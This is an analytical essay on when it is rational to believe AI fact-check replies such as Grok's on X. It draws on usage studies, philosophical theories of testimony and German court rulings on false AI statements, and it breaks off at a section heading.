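# When it is rational to believe an AI fact-check of a disputed public claim

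## AI fact-check replies and what it means to believe one

An AI fact-check reply is a public answer that an AI system posts on a social platform when a user asks whether someone's post is true. The best-known examples are on X (formerly Twitter), where users ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar account there. Each reply rates the claim true, false, or mixed, or gives no answer. Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check and may spend days on one, whereas a bot answers within about a minute, on any post a user chooses, and no editor reads the reply first.

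How much to believe an AI fact-check reply depends partly on facts about the bot, such as how often its verdicts are right, and partly on what it means to believe something because you were told it.

### From a doubted post to a public answer

Suppose a user of X posts that violent crime in a certain city doubled last year. Another user, who lives there, doubts it and replies to the post, tagging the bot with the usual question, "@grok is this true?" About a minute later, Grok's account replies to her with the verdict "false" and perhaps a sentence or two about police figures. The person who made the claim and anyone who opens the thread afterwards can also read the reply.

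Users began tagging Grok in posts on X in March 2025. According to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, they could continue an exchange by replying again without a new tag, but Grok did not answer a follow-up request in heise's test on 7 March.

Grok is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. X says on a help page that xAI trained it on publicly available data and on data sets curated by human reviewers. Grok can also search public posts on X and the live web, and the software determines for each query whether to search. In the crime case, Grok may have found the police department's annual table and summarised it, or it may have run no search and produced the "false" verdict from patterns in its training text, which cannot include figures the police released after training ended. X warns on the same page that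 Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and tells users to check its answers.

The asker often cannot tell which of the two happened. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had another language model, Claude, sort the answers by the evidence in them. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned only unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% cited no evidence at all. About seven in ten replies therefore gave the reader no identifiable source to check.

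If she gets an answer, the only thing she can count on is that it will be quick. The median delay in that sample was 59 seconds, and the middle half of replies took between 45 and 75 seconds. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found a median of 2.68 minutes for spring 2025. But many requests get no reply. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it between August and November 2025.

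### How much people use it, and for what

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues made the largest count of fact-checking requests, covering English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. An earlier version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, gave a total of 1,671,841. The September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite, gives 1,555,275. In the earlier version, fact-checks were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which would mean about 22 million interactions.

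Other teams found a larger share. Bobek and colleagues sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, and classed 17.8% of the prompts as attempts to verify something. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of 41,735 interactions as fact-checking. The gap probably comes more from how each team defined a "fact-check" than from any change in habit, though the samples also cover different months and languages. By all of these counts, people mostly use the bot for other things, chiefly to ask for information. Still, the newsletter Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on the platform.

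The requests concentrate on politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren's final sample of 29,294 posts included 4,530 on war and geopolitics, 4,378 on politics and government, and 1,608 on crime, law and safety. These counts are rough because the keyword method classified 12,106 posts as "other or unclear". About nine in ten answered queries were about whether a stated claim was true, as in the crime case. Most of the rest were about disputed quotations and doubtful images. Grok's verdict was true for 40.0% of the posts with an answer, false for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%. It gave no verdict on the other 2.1%.

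Some users who ask for a fact-check don't want an answer. Wack and Warren coded 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no real question, and some users tag the bot only to mock a poster. Mei and colleagues describe a related use, in which one user in an argument asks Grok to settle it, a role they call "truth arbiter". This matters for belief because the people expected to accept the verdict include an opponent who never asked for it. Renault's team found that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse is true for Perplexity. They also found that supporters of both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans.

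Few people see any one reply. The median reply in the spring 2025 sample had 44 views, and half of those that Mei's team followed had 20 or fewer after two days. In the spring sample, 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. The readers of a verdict are therefore typically the person who asked for it and a few others in the thread, and most askers have little experience of the bot to judge it by.

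On 12 March 2026 X restricted in-thread "Ask Grok" replies to paying subscribers, as Pluboard's *X puts 'Ask Grok' AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported. Free users instead got a notice that "Ask Grok" was available only on the Premium and Premium+ tiers, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. By October 2026 the rule was looser, and Wack and Warren describe a limit to Premium subscribers only at times of high demand. When the limit applies, free users can still question Grok through its own tab on X or at grok.com, according to GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To 'Ask Grok' to Premium Users*, but with limited capabilities and outside the public thread.

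X's other means of correction is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note once contributors with differing rating histories find it helpful. Only 968 (3.3%) of Wack and Warren's 29,294 posts carried a displayed note, so readers usually had no public check on these posts other than any reply from Grok.

### Testimony, credence and acceptance

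Philosophers use "testimony" to mean someone telling others that something is so, as a source of their belief. Almost everything the doubting resident knows about crime beyond her own street came from the testimony of police statisticians, reporters and neighbours. A reply from Grok looks like testimony because it is a plain statement in answer to a person's question. But nobody looked at the figures to answer her or composed the sentence, so it is unclear who the "someone" in the definition would be. Perhaps the verdict "false" is closer to a thermometer reading, which gives people reason to believe something without anyone telling them so.

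This matters least when the reply contains a link, because she can open the police table and base her belief on that, using the bot as a search engine. More often, the reply gives no source, and whatever she comes to believe rests on the reply itself.

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 she is certain the claim is false, at 1 she is certain it is true, and at 0.5 she thinks it as likely as not. Credence in a claim and credence in its denial add up to 1. If the resident began at 0.5 on the doubling and the reply takes her down to 0.25, her credence that crime did not double has gone up from 0.5 to 0.75. (The numbers are only for illustration. The size of the move she ought to make depends on how accurate the bot is.)

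Renault's team ran a preregistered survey experiment, with its design fixed publicly in advance, on 1,592 participants in the United States. Reading fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. This is a change in credence, and it does not show whether any participant would have told a friend the verdict as a known fact.

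Passing it on in that way would be acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of reasoning, acting or telling others. Credence comes in degrees, but for a given purpose a person either accepts a claim or doesn't, and the purpose largely determines how much credence is enough. At a credence of 0.75, the resident has ample reason not to repost the claim, but not enough to tell her neighbours that the poster is spreading falsehoods, because she would have a one in four chance of being wrong about him. She can also easily check the police department's website, so she has little reason to settle the question on the bot's word. She is right to have raised her credence in the bot's verdict without accepting it.

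Another reason to distinguish accepting a claim from having a high credence in it is that a person who accepts a claim uses it as a premise and stops tracking her doubt about it. Suppose she accepts ten verdicts in the course of an argument, each with a credence of 0.9, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. She would notice this problem if she kept track of her credences, but not if she treated each verdict as settled.

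A person can also accept a claim without believing it. A local reporter who gives the doubling a credence of 0.3 may assume it for an afternoon to work out which records she would need to request if it were true. She has accepted the claim only for that purpose and will drop it once she no longer needs it.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, strongly advises against trusting Grok for a one-off judgement on fast-moving news, but allows in the same paragraph that its assessments may be more right than wrong at scale. The two points are consistent, because being right more often than not would be a reason to let a verdict shift one's credence somewhat, but not to act as though a single verdict settled the question.

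### Three kinds of contested claim

People dispute claims for different reasons, and the reason affects what a verdict of "false" can amount to.

After an attack or in the first days of a war, only a small circle of people knows what happened, and a search returns mostly other people's guesses. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes what was circulating in June 2025, including AI-generated footage of strikes that never took place and old war images that users passed off as new. Mantzarlis lists other events about which Grok confidently spread misinformation, including the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. A firm verdict at that stage is a forecast of what the evidence will show, even if it is worded as fact. The sensible answer is often that nobody knows yet, and a bot that declines on one post in fifty seems unlikely to give that answer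 often enough.

Other claims have strong evidence behind them but remain disputed for political reasons, such as the claims that human activity is warming the climate and that childhood vaccines do not cause autism. A verdict on such a claim can be right even if many people reject it. How many reject it depends more on the depth of the political disagreement than on the state of the evidence, so angry replies under a bot's answer give a reader little reason to doubt it.

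The third kind of claim depends partly on values or definitions. "The mayor's crime policy has failed" is partly factual, but two people who agree on every number may still disagree about it because they differ over what the policy was for or how much improvement would count as success. A one-word verdict on such a claim has to be based on someone's standard, and the reply may not make clear whose.

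The crime post can belong to any of these, depending on when it goes up and what its author means. In early January, the police may not have released any figures for the last months of the year, and neither the poster nor the bot can know yet whether violent crime doubled. By summer, the full figures are out. If they show a 9% rise, the evidence against a doubling is strong, and people who keep repeating the claim are continuing a political dispute. The wording can also be ambiguous. The FBI's category of violent crime covers murder and non-negligent manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. If the poster means only killings, and killings in a small city rose from six to twelve, the post is right about killings but may be badly wrong about the FBI's total. "The city" might mean the municipality or the whole metropolitan area, and "last year" might mean the calendar year or the past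 twelve months.

Even with a fixed definition and complete figures, the verdict "false" rules out less than readers tend to think. It means only that violent crime did not double. The post would also be false if violent crime had risen by 60%, so the reply gives a resident no grounds to believe that crime fell.

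## Establish whether anyone stands behind the answer

If a police statistician tells the resident that violent crime did not double and a neighbour challenges her, she can say who told her and refer him to the police department. She has nobody obvious to refer him to if she believes it because Grok rated the post false. Philosophers disagree about whether this weakens her reason to believe the verdict or only changes who has to defend it.

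### What a speaker adds by telling you something

On the assurance account, testimony gives you a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues for this by contrasting speech with ordinary evidence. A photograph of a flooded street is a reason to believe that the street flooded, whatever the photographer wanted you to think, but it loses most of its value as evidence if you learn that somebody staged it to convince you. People who tell you things nearly always choose their words to convince you, yet you rely on them anyway. If speech worked as photographs do, Moran argues, it would be "doctored evidence". He concludes that a speaker creates a different kind of reason by openly making herself answerable for what she says.

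*On the alleged perversity of the evidential view of testimony* disputes Moran's starting point, arguing that there is no reason to think that making a statement deliberately reduces its value as evidence. Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book, also doubts that an assurance is something other than evidence.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, makes the account depend on whom the speaker addresses. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells you something when she asserts it intending you to gain a provisional entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and you do recognise it. You don't first need evidence that she is reliable. In his example, a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he takes this as no reason at all to think it is noon, he slights her. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could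 have ignored it without slighting her, because she had not invited him to trust her. Because the entitlement is provisional, she has no cause to feel slighted if he has just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post. He then has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a reason for belief.

When a speaker invites a listener to trust her, he may hold her to account if she turns out to have had no reason for what she told him. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls this passing the buck and treats it as a main argument for the assurance view. Suppose Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and Macy asks you to prove it. Instead of searching the stacks, you can answer that Frost told you, and it is then up to Frost to defend the claim. If he can't, he deserves criticism for having told you. Assurance theorists hold that evidence works differently,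 since a person who draws a conclusion from a photograph has to defend it himself.

The hardest problem for the account is that a speaker can accept responsibility for a claim and still be wrong. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose colleagues accepted his assurances about his data until 2011, when it came out that he had made data up. He had the training, the publications and a reputation to defend. His assurances entitled his colleagues to blame him afterwards, but they didn't make his data reliable.

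### Reputation as a stake

In the draft paper *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) keep the idea that the speaker's choice to speak matters, but they say it matters as evidence. On their staking view, anyone who tells you something puts her reputation as a source at risk. She wants people to believe her next time, so she has a motive to speak only when she has good grounds. Her choice to speak is therefore some evidence that she is right. They compare this to learning that Dean has bet money on rain tomorrow. His bet gives you a little evidence of rain, and more evidence the more he stands to lose, and you can use that evidence without trusting him.

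Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a man has good information on 60 of every 100 questions people ask him, and is right about those 95% of the time. On the other 40 he can only guess, and is right half the time. If he answers everything, he is right 77% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). If fear of looking foolish keeps him quiet whenever he would be guessing, his answers are right 95% of the time. He knows no more than before, but his willingness to answer is now evidence that he has good information.

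The view also explains why readers discount anonymous sources, who have less to lose. Words that someone says at gunpoint or in his sleep carry no weight under this view, because he did not choose them with his reputation in mind.

By this standard, the mere existence of a reply from Grok is very weak evidence, because Grok almost never withholds a verdict when it answers a post. It leaves four in ten calls unanswered, but that would filter out errors only if it would have got most of those calls wrong, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. So Grok behaves much more like the man who answers everything.

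The company does have a reputation to lose, but few people see any one reply, so one wrong verdict on a local crime post does it almost no harm. It risks more from a pattern of errors, or from one spectacular error about somebody famous, which gives it a reason to care about accuracy on average. That incentive competes with others. X advertises Grok's "rebellious streak" and promises to keep users entertained, and a company can do well with a bot that is more entertaining than trustworthy.

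### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the much stronger claim that a machine's output can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

The argument begins with the American philosopher Robert Brandom's premise that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker. If you claim that an object is made wholly of copper, you commit yourself to its conducting electricity, you rule out its being aluminium, and you owe other people a defence if they ask. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to get out, says the right words without making the claim.

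Sparrow and Flenady then add that machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do. Most writers on AI ethics agree, though their reasons vary. Sparrow and Flenady argue that to hold someone responsible, we have to be able to imagine that person feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and that we make sense of remorse through faces and bodies. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Their argument doesn't depend on this explanation, because it requires only that machines are not responsible.

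If assertion requires responsibility and machines cannot have it, it follows that machines cannot assert, and so cannot testify. Sparrow and Flenady go on to say that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine.

This last step is too strong, as their own main example shows. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. The parrot makes no claim, but Brandom allows that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two go together, just as she might rely on a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady apply this comparison to AI. They accept that a person can watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, but she cannot blame the machine if it is wrong. So a verdict from a bot that nobody vouches for may still carry information,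 but the reader is the only person there to defend the conclusion.

Sparrow and Flenady think that someone who vouches for a machine's output must be suitably placed and qualified, and will usually need some way to check that the machine is working. She need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has seen it perform reliably and that her peers respect her judgement. If someone disputes an output she vouched for, replying that the machine said so would be an excuse, not a justification. Nor can a community settle the matter for good, because it may later decide that relying on the machine was irresponsible, much as later judges can overturn a precedent. This is why Sparrow and Flenady think people can only plaster over the gap.

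They suggest that ChatGPT's inability to stop when a light turns red counts against its having the concept of red at all, even though it can report that red things are coloured. This illustration is out of date, because AI systems now act as well as write. The *Terms of Service* of the company behind Grok cover actions such as sending messages, changing files and dealing with financial institutions on a user's behalf. Their argument can still hold, because a system that stops at red lights still cannot answer for failing to stop.

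*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets a lower bar than moral agency, with two conditions for an AI system to make assertions. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they serve to say how things are. The agents who deal with the system must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms, and people need some way to hold one another to those norms.

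A language model with only initial training fails the first condition, since that training aims at plausible continuations of text, whether or not they are true. A model that developers have trained further for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn judge that such models still fail the condition about sanctions. A fact-checking bot like Grok probably belongs with the further-trained models, since it is useful only if its answers describe the world.

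X lets users give a Grok conversation a thumbs-down and may use that feedback in training. A user might object that this is a sanction, but it changes later versions of the model much as a technician recalibrates a thermometer, and it is hard to see it as holding the bot to account for misleading her. The objection would be stronger if a system had a lasting public standing that it could lose and that affected what it did next. Such a system is easier to imagine building than a machine that feels remorse, so the choice between the two accounts could matter for future systems even though they agree about Grok.

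Butlin and Viebahn also point out that AI systems can produce proxy assertions on behalf of human agents. A press officer who issues a statement drafted by a chatbot has asserted its contents. For a chatbot's reply on X, the question is whether any person or company asserts the contents as the press officer does.

### Who answers for a reply from Grok

SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the company that makes the AI and the obvious candidate to stand behind its answers, plainly refuses to do so. In its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, the company tells users that they "should not rely on Output as the truth" and must check it before they use or share it. It adds that wrong output does not represent its views, provides everything "as is", and requires users to cover its legal costs if their use of the output leads to a claim.

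Those terms do not apply to Grok's replies on X, which come under X's own terms. *User Responsibility for All Content Including AI Outputs*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the version of 5 May 2026. It makes users responsible for any content they provide or use, including "outputs, and/or information obtained or created through the Services". X's help page also leaves users to check the replies. These documents therefore make the user responsible for a reply she requested because she didn't know the answer.

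Hinchman describes people doing something similar in conversation. A speaker can assert what she wants you to believe while steering you away from taking it as something she told you, so that you can't hold her to it later. On X, however, the verdict appears in the thread as a plain statement, and the withdrawal is on pages that few readers of the thread will ever open.

A provider's conduct is a better guide than its disclaimers to whether it stands behind an answer, because many publishers disclaim liability on their websites and still print corrections when they get something wrong. Two German court cases give some examples of providers' conduct.

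On 6 August 2025 Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. It included Campact, a campaigning association, and said that a high share of Campact's money came from federal funds. Grok cited the news programme Tagesschau and reports of the German parliament as its sources. Campact denied receiving any state money and went to court. On 23 September the regional court in Hamburg granted a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, names xAI as the other party. xAI had a chance to support the claim but submitted nothing. The reply was still online 48 days after Grok posted it.

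The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. It reasoned that users would not discount the statements for that reason, and might give them special weight because the bot described its answers as based on facts. The company was responsible for the statements as operator of the account, and it had made them its own by presenting them there.

LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, gave fuller reasons in its judgment of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. An overview had linked a publishing house to fraud and subscription traps. The court found that the summary had connected the publisher to unrelated firms and that the first source listed did not mention the publisher. Google argued that users could check the summary through its links and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that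 a speaker remains liable for a statement even if the audience could have found out that it was false. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Google also told the court that the text had changed through machine learning and that users could no longer find it. A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. That helps people who search later, but anyone who believed the earlier version would not learn from the change that it was wrong. A newspaper that prints a correction at least admits that it made a mistake.

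These rulings give a reader only limited reason to believe a fact-check. They make companies answerable to the people and organisations that a false statement harms, but the resident who asked about the crime rate is not among them and has no claim if the verdict is wrong. The responsibility a court imposes also differs from the responsibility a speaker accepts. Sparrow and Flenady worry about people holding someone responsible who is unwilling to vouch for a statement, or unable to because nobody at the company may know how the machine produced it. On the staking view, the rulings should give readers a little more reason to believe claims about named companies and people, because errors there can now be expensive, at least in Germany. They give companies no comparable incentive to be accurate about a city's crime figures.

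In some cases, other people come closer to vouching for the answer. If a reply links to the police department's table, the department is responsible for the figures but not for the bot's summary of them, and both German cases involved false statements that came with sources. A user who reposts a verdict as settled fact also takes on some responsibility, though she is seldom qualified to vouch for the bot. For the typical reply without an identifiable source, nobody vouches for the answer as the press officer would.

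### Readers who overhear the answer

The assurance account has trouble with people who hear a statement meant for someone else. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey sets out this objection in *Learning from Words* (2008). In Maitra and Nolan's version, Dean tells Irene that redback spiders are very common in the area. Aaron is eavesdropping, and Dean, who dislikes him, would rather he were not warned. Aaron still seems to have exactly as much reason as Irene to believe the claim. If so, Dean's invitation to Irene to trust him added nothing to her reason, and the account is based on the wrong feature of testimony.

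Like Aaron, many people on X read answers to questions someone else asked. The resident asked Grok her question, and perhaps forty other people read the answer. It would be strange if she were entitled to believe the verdict "false" and they were not, since they all read the same answer and have the same evidence for it.

Assurance theorists can answer that a bystander gets the evidence but not the right to complain. Nickel reports that Benjamin McMyler, who defends a version of the account, compares an assurance to a promise. If you overhear a man promise to repay your friend, you have good evidence that he will pay, but only your friend can demand the money. Similarly, Aaron may treat Dean's words as evidence but cannot demand that Dean justify them. John Turri found some evidence that people don't ordinarily think bystanders have the right to refer challenges back to the speaker. Krista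 Lawlor disagrees and gives bystanders the same right to challenge the speaker as the person addressed. Nickel suspects that privacy explains the intuition that bystanders lack this right, because it is rude to interrogate someone about a conversation you weren't part of.

A defender can also count more people as the audience. A reporter who publishes an article is telling all her readers, and Hinchman counts a journal's readers among the people a speaker may mean to tell. A public reply on X could likewise address everyone who opens the thread, so none of them would be eavesdroppers. That seems right for a human fact-checker who replies in public, but it does not help with Aaron, whom Dean never meant to tell.

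The promise comparison is the better answer, but it greatly limits the role of the assurance. If Aaron and Irene have equally good evidence about the spiders, Dean's knowledge of the area makes each of them likely to be right, and the assurance only settles whom Irene may blame. Someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true could do without the assurance.

The objection has little force in Grok's case, because nobody has given the asker an assurance that the bystanders lack. She too is in Aaron's position, reading words that no person addressed to her. The only real difference might come from personalisation. X says that it may use a person's profile, posts and interests to customise Grok's responses. If that extends to public replies, a bystander could be reading an answer tailored to the asker's background, and might have received a different one had he asked.

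### Believing a reply that nobody vouches for

Another example from Maitra and Nolan closely fits the resident's position. Betsy tells Irene that the Goulburn Road is a shortcut to Sydney. Irene passes this on to Dean, who is driving, and they get lost. If Irene defends herself by saying "But Betsy told me", Dean can fairly reply that she shouldn't believe everything she hears. Her defence is much stronger if she can add that Betsy has always given her good directions before. Maitra and Nolan use this against the assurance account because it suggests that, even between people, passing responsibility back to the speaker is a weak defence unless the speaker has a good record. An assurance theorist can correctly answer that Irene may still complain to Betsy, though complaining to Betsy doesn't solve Dean's problem.

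With Grok, the resident cannot make even that complaint effectively. She can ask the bot how it knows, and it may reply with another paragraph, perhaps including a useful link or reversing the verdict and apologising. But nobody has accepted blame for the earlier answer or put a reputation behind the new one. When her neighbour asks why she thinks the post is wrong, she can't name anyone who stands behind Grok's answer, so she has to defend the belief herself.

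She can still do that job, because the verdict isn't worthless just because she has lost the right to pass the demand on. She can treat it like an instrument reading if she has some idea how often such verdicts are right and whether the bot handles this sort of claim well. If she has no idea about either, it should move her credence only a little.

If the reply has a working link to the police department's annual table, she can tell the neighbour that the police published the figure, and he can take further questions to someone whose job includes answering them. She has to open the table first, though, because the false reply about Campact also named respectable sources.

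## Decide whether the answer deserves belief by default

The resident who reads "false" under the crime post often has no idea how good Grok is at such questions. She could still believe the reply unless she finds a reason to doubt it, as people often do with one another. A visitor to a foreign city, for example, asks a stranger the way to his hotel and follows the directions. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether he needs evidence about the stranger before he may believe her. Most arguments that he needs none depend on facts about people, and few of those facts hold for a bot.

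### Evidence first or belief first

David Hume thought that the visitor needs evidence. He wrote in 1748 that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to perception, memory and inference. For example, I hear a woman make a claim, I remember that people like her have usually been right about this sort of thing, and I infer that she is probably right.

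In the modern version of reductionism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated reason to doubt it. Global reductionists look for evidence that people's reports are generally true. Local reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, look for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

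Their best argument is that believing by default is gullible. Suppose you read a claim on a stranger's blog and have no reason to doubt him only because you know nothing about him. If that were enough, your ignorance would give you a right to believe him, and learning more about him could only put that right at risk. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. She thinks a passer-by would be irrational to believe it, though nothing the passer-by knows counts against it. Christopher Green doubts that this shows much about testimony, because someone who suddenly found himself in a strange room would trust what he saw through the window without first ruling out that it was a television screen.

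Anti-reductionists, including Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in recent decades, hold that you are entitled by default to believe what someone tells you unless you have reason to doubt it. Reid argued that if trust came from experience, babies would trust least and adults most. If people are born with it, he argued, it should be "strongest in childhood", and it is. A three-year-old learns from her parents even though she has not checked enough of their statements to have evidence that they are reliable.

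Coady adds that adults are not much better placed. Nobody has time to check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and geography. If I check Alice's report by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I am using testimony to support testimony. A strict global reductionist would have to say that hardly anyone is entitled to believe most of what they learned at school.

Fricker compromises by requiring adults, but not young children, to have evidence that a speaker is trustworthy. The lost visitor is a harder case for her because he is an adult who knows nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon's reductionist answer is that the setting supplies evidence even when the speaker is unknown. For instance, the stranger probably lives nearby and would gain nothing by misdirecting him. Fricker also expects hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, and some anti-reductionists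 accept a similar duty, so the two sides give fairly similar advice for conversations between adults. They disagree more about sources whose signs of untrustworthiness a hearer can't read.

### Which grounds for the default hold for a bot

We are entitled to believe what people tell us by default partly because we share a language with them. Coady, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, argues that nobody could learn what a community's words mean unless its members mostly used them to say true things. Children learn "dog" because adults tend to say it when there is a dog. Grok writes understandable English because its developers trained it on text by people who had learned their words this way. But the argument shows at most that human reports on everyday matters are mostly true. It doesn't show that a new sentence about last year's crime figures, assembled by a program from those reports,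 is likely to be true.

Burge's argument is also about comprehension. If you understand a message that is presented to you as true, then on its face it comes from a rational source, and you may rely on such a source unless there is reason not to. Until recently, only people could produce fluent answers to questions about crime figures, so fluent prose was a good sign of a mind behind it. Now that language models can produce such answers too, fluency is no longer a good sign of one.

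Burge extended his view to some computers. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a program to check 1,834 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The check took over a month of computing and is too long for anyone to do by hand. Burge argued that they could believe the output by default, much as a mathematician may rely on remembering that she proved a lemma that morning. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree, because the program carried out steps that Appel and Haken understood and would have taken themselves. They argue that this entitlement doesn't cover a large language model, since nobody can say what procedure it follows. They compare the model to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has a strong record, people have inductive grounds to believe him,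 but no default entitlement.

They write about mathematics, but their reasoning and their remedy seem to apply at least as well to a reply about crime. They propose having the model write out its proof and checking it with a program whose steps people understand. The resident can use the police table as a similar check. If it lists 3,100 violent crimes for one year and 3,380 for the next, she can calculate the 9% rise herself, however Grok arrived at "false".

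Another reason to believe testimony by default is the speaker's sincerity. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth as well as to believe what they are told. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that chatbots have no equivalent disposition, because sincerity requires that a speaker could say something other than what they believe, and a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense.

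Paul Faulkner argues that hearers need more evidence for testimony than for perception precisely because people can lie. A bot with no motive to lie might therefore deserve more default trust than a person, but most false statements about crime rates are probably not lies. Sincerity also protects hearers from guesses, since a sincere friend who hasn't seen the figures will usually say so. Magnus points out that a chatbot's output doesn't separate conjecture from assertion in this way, and Grok seldom withholds a verdict when it answers. Training a model to admit ignorance more often would restore some of what sincerity provides, but readers would need evidence that the training had worked.

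The strongest reason to believe testimony by default is that we couldn't learn anything without trusting others, but this reason doesn't apply to Grok. A child who refused to believe anyone without evidence would never learn to speak. The resident can ignore Grok and still learn about crime from the police, newspapers and neighbours. She can also test Grok against sources she already has reason to trust, so the check isn't circular. A reductionist might object that the police table is testimony too. That matters for whether testimony in general deserves belief, but the resident is only deciding whether to add one more source to those she has.

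A default entitlement would not help her for long either, because she may already have defeaters, such as X's own warning about Grok or reports of its errors during attacks and wars. A general warning is a weak defeater, since every source makes mistakes, but it gives her reason to ask how often Grok does. A reader who had never heard of these problems would keep the entitlement for longer, so the person who knew least about the bot would have the best claim to believe it, which is an uncomfortable result. Anti-reductionists who require hearers to stay alert for defeaters can avoid some of this, but then the reader has to look for them.

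### Reliability without a speaker's mind

Another approach is to consider how reliable the source is, regardless of what the hearer knows about it. On process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that it does. A child who sees a dog in the garden has a justified belief because her eyes work, though she knows nothing about optics. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding what truth is, as long as they track it reliably.

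Lackey gives a reason to think that a speaker's beliefs matter less than philosophers used to assume. On an older view, testimony only passes on knowledge that the speaker already has, so nobody could learn anything from a bot that knows nothing. Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks and tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. Her pupils believe it because she said it, and they seem to come to know it although she doesn't know it.

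Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Learning from Words* contrasts this "statement view" with the opposing belief view. Zimmerman's (2008) review of the book distinguishes being reliable as a believer from being reliable as a speaker. Stella, a teacher, is unreliable about human origins as a believer but reliable as a speaker because she sticks to the textbook. A Grok reply that accurately summarises the police table is quite like her lesson. But if Grok ran no search and replied only from patterns in older text, it had no equivalent of the textbook for last year's crime.

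Zimmerman adds that the testimony has to be safe and sensitive. Roughly, testimony is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Sensitivity matters a great deal for the crime post. Violent crime seldom doubles in a year, so a bot that rated every such post false would nearly always be right. But the resident would have received the same verdict if crime in her city had doubled, so she would learn nothing about her city from the reply that she couldn't have inferred from knowing that doublings are rare.

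Lackey would not simply apply her theory to Grok. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey thinks people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, whose intentions and motives set them apart from other sources. On Lackey's hybrid view, the speaker must in fact be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reasons of their own, though these only need to be strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. If the view does extend to bots, the bot must be reliable and the resident needs only a little evidence.

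Believing an answer only because its source is reliable also has a drawback. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliabilist justification, which language models can provide, from reflective justification, which requires access to good reasons for the belief. Hila worries that people who settle for reliably correct answers will understand less. The resident might correctly believe that the post is false and still know almost nothing about how crime in her city has changed.

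### Reliable at what?

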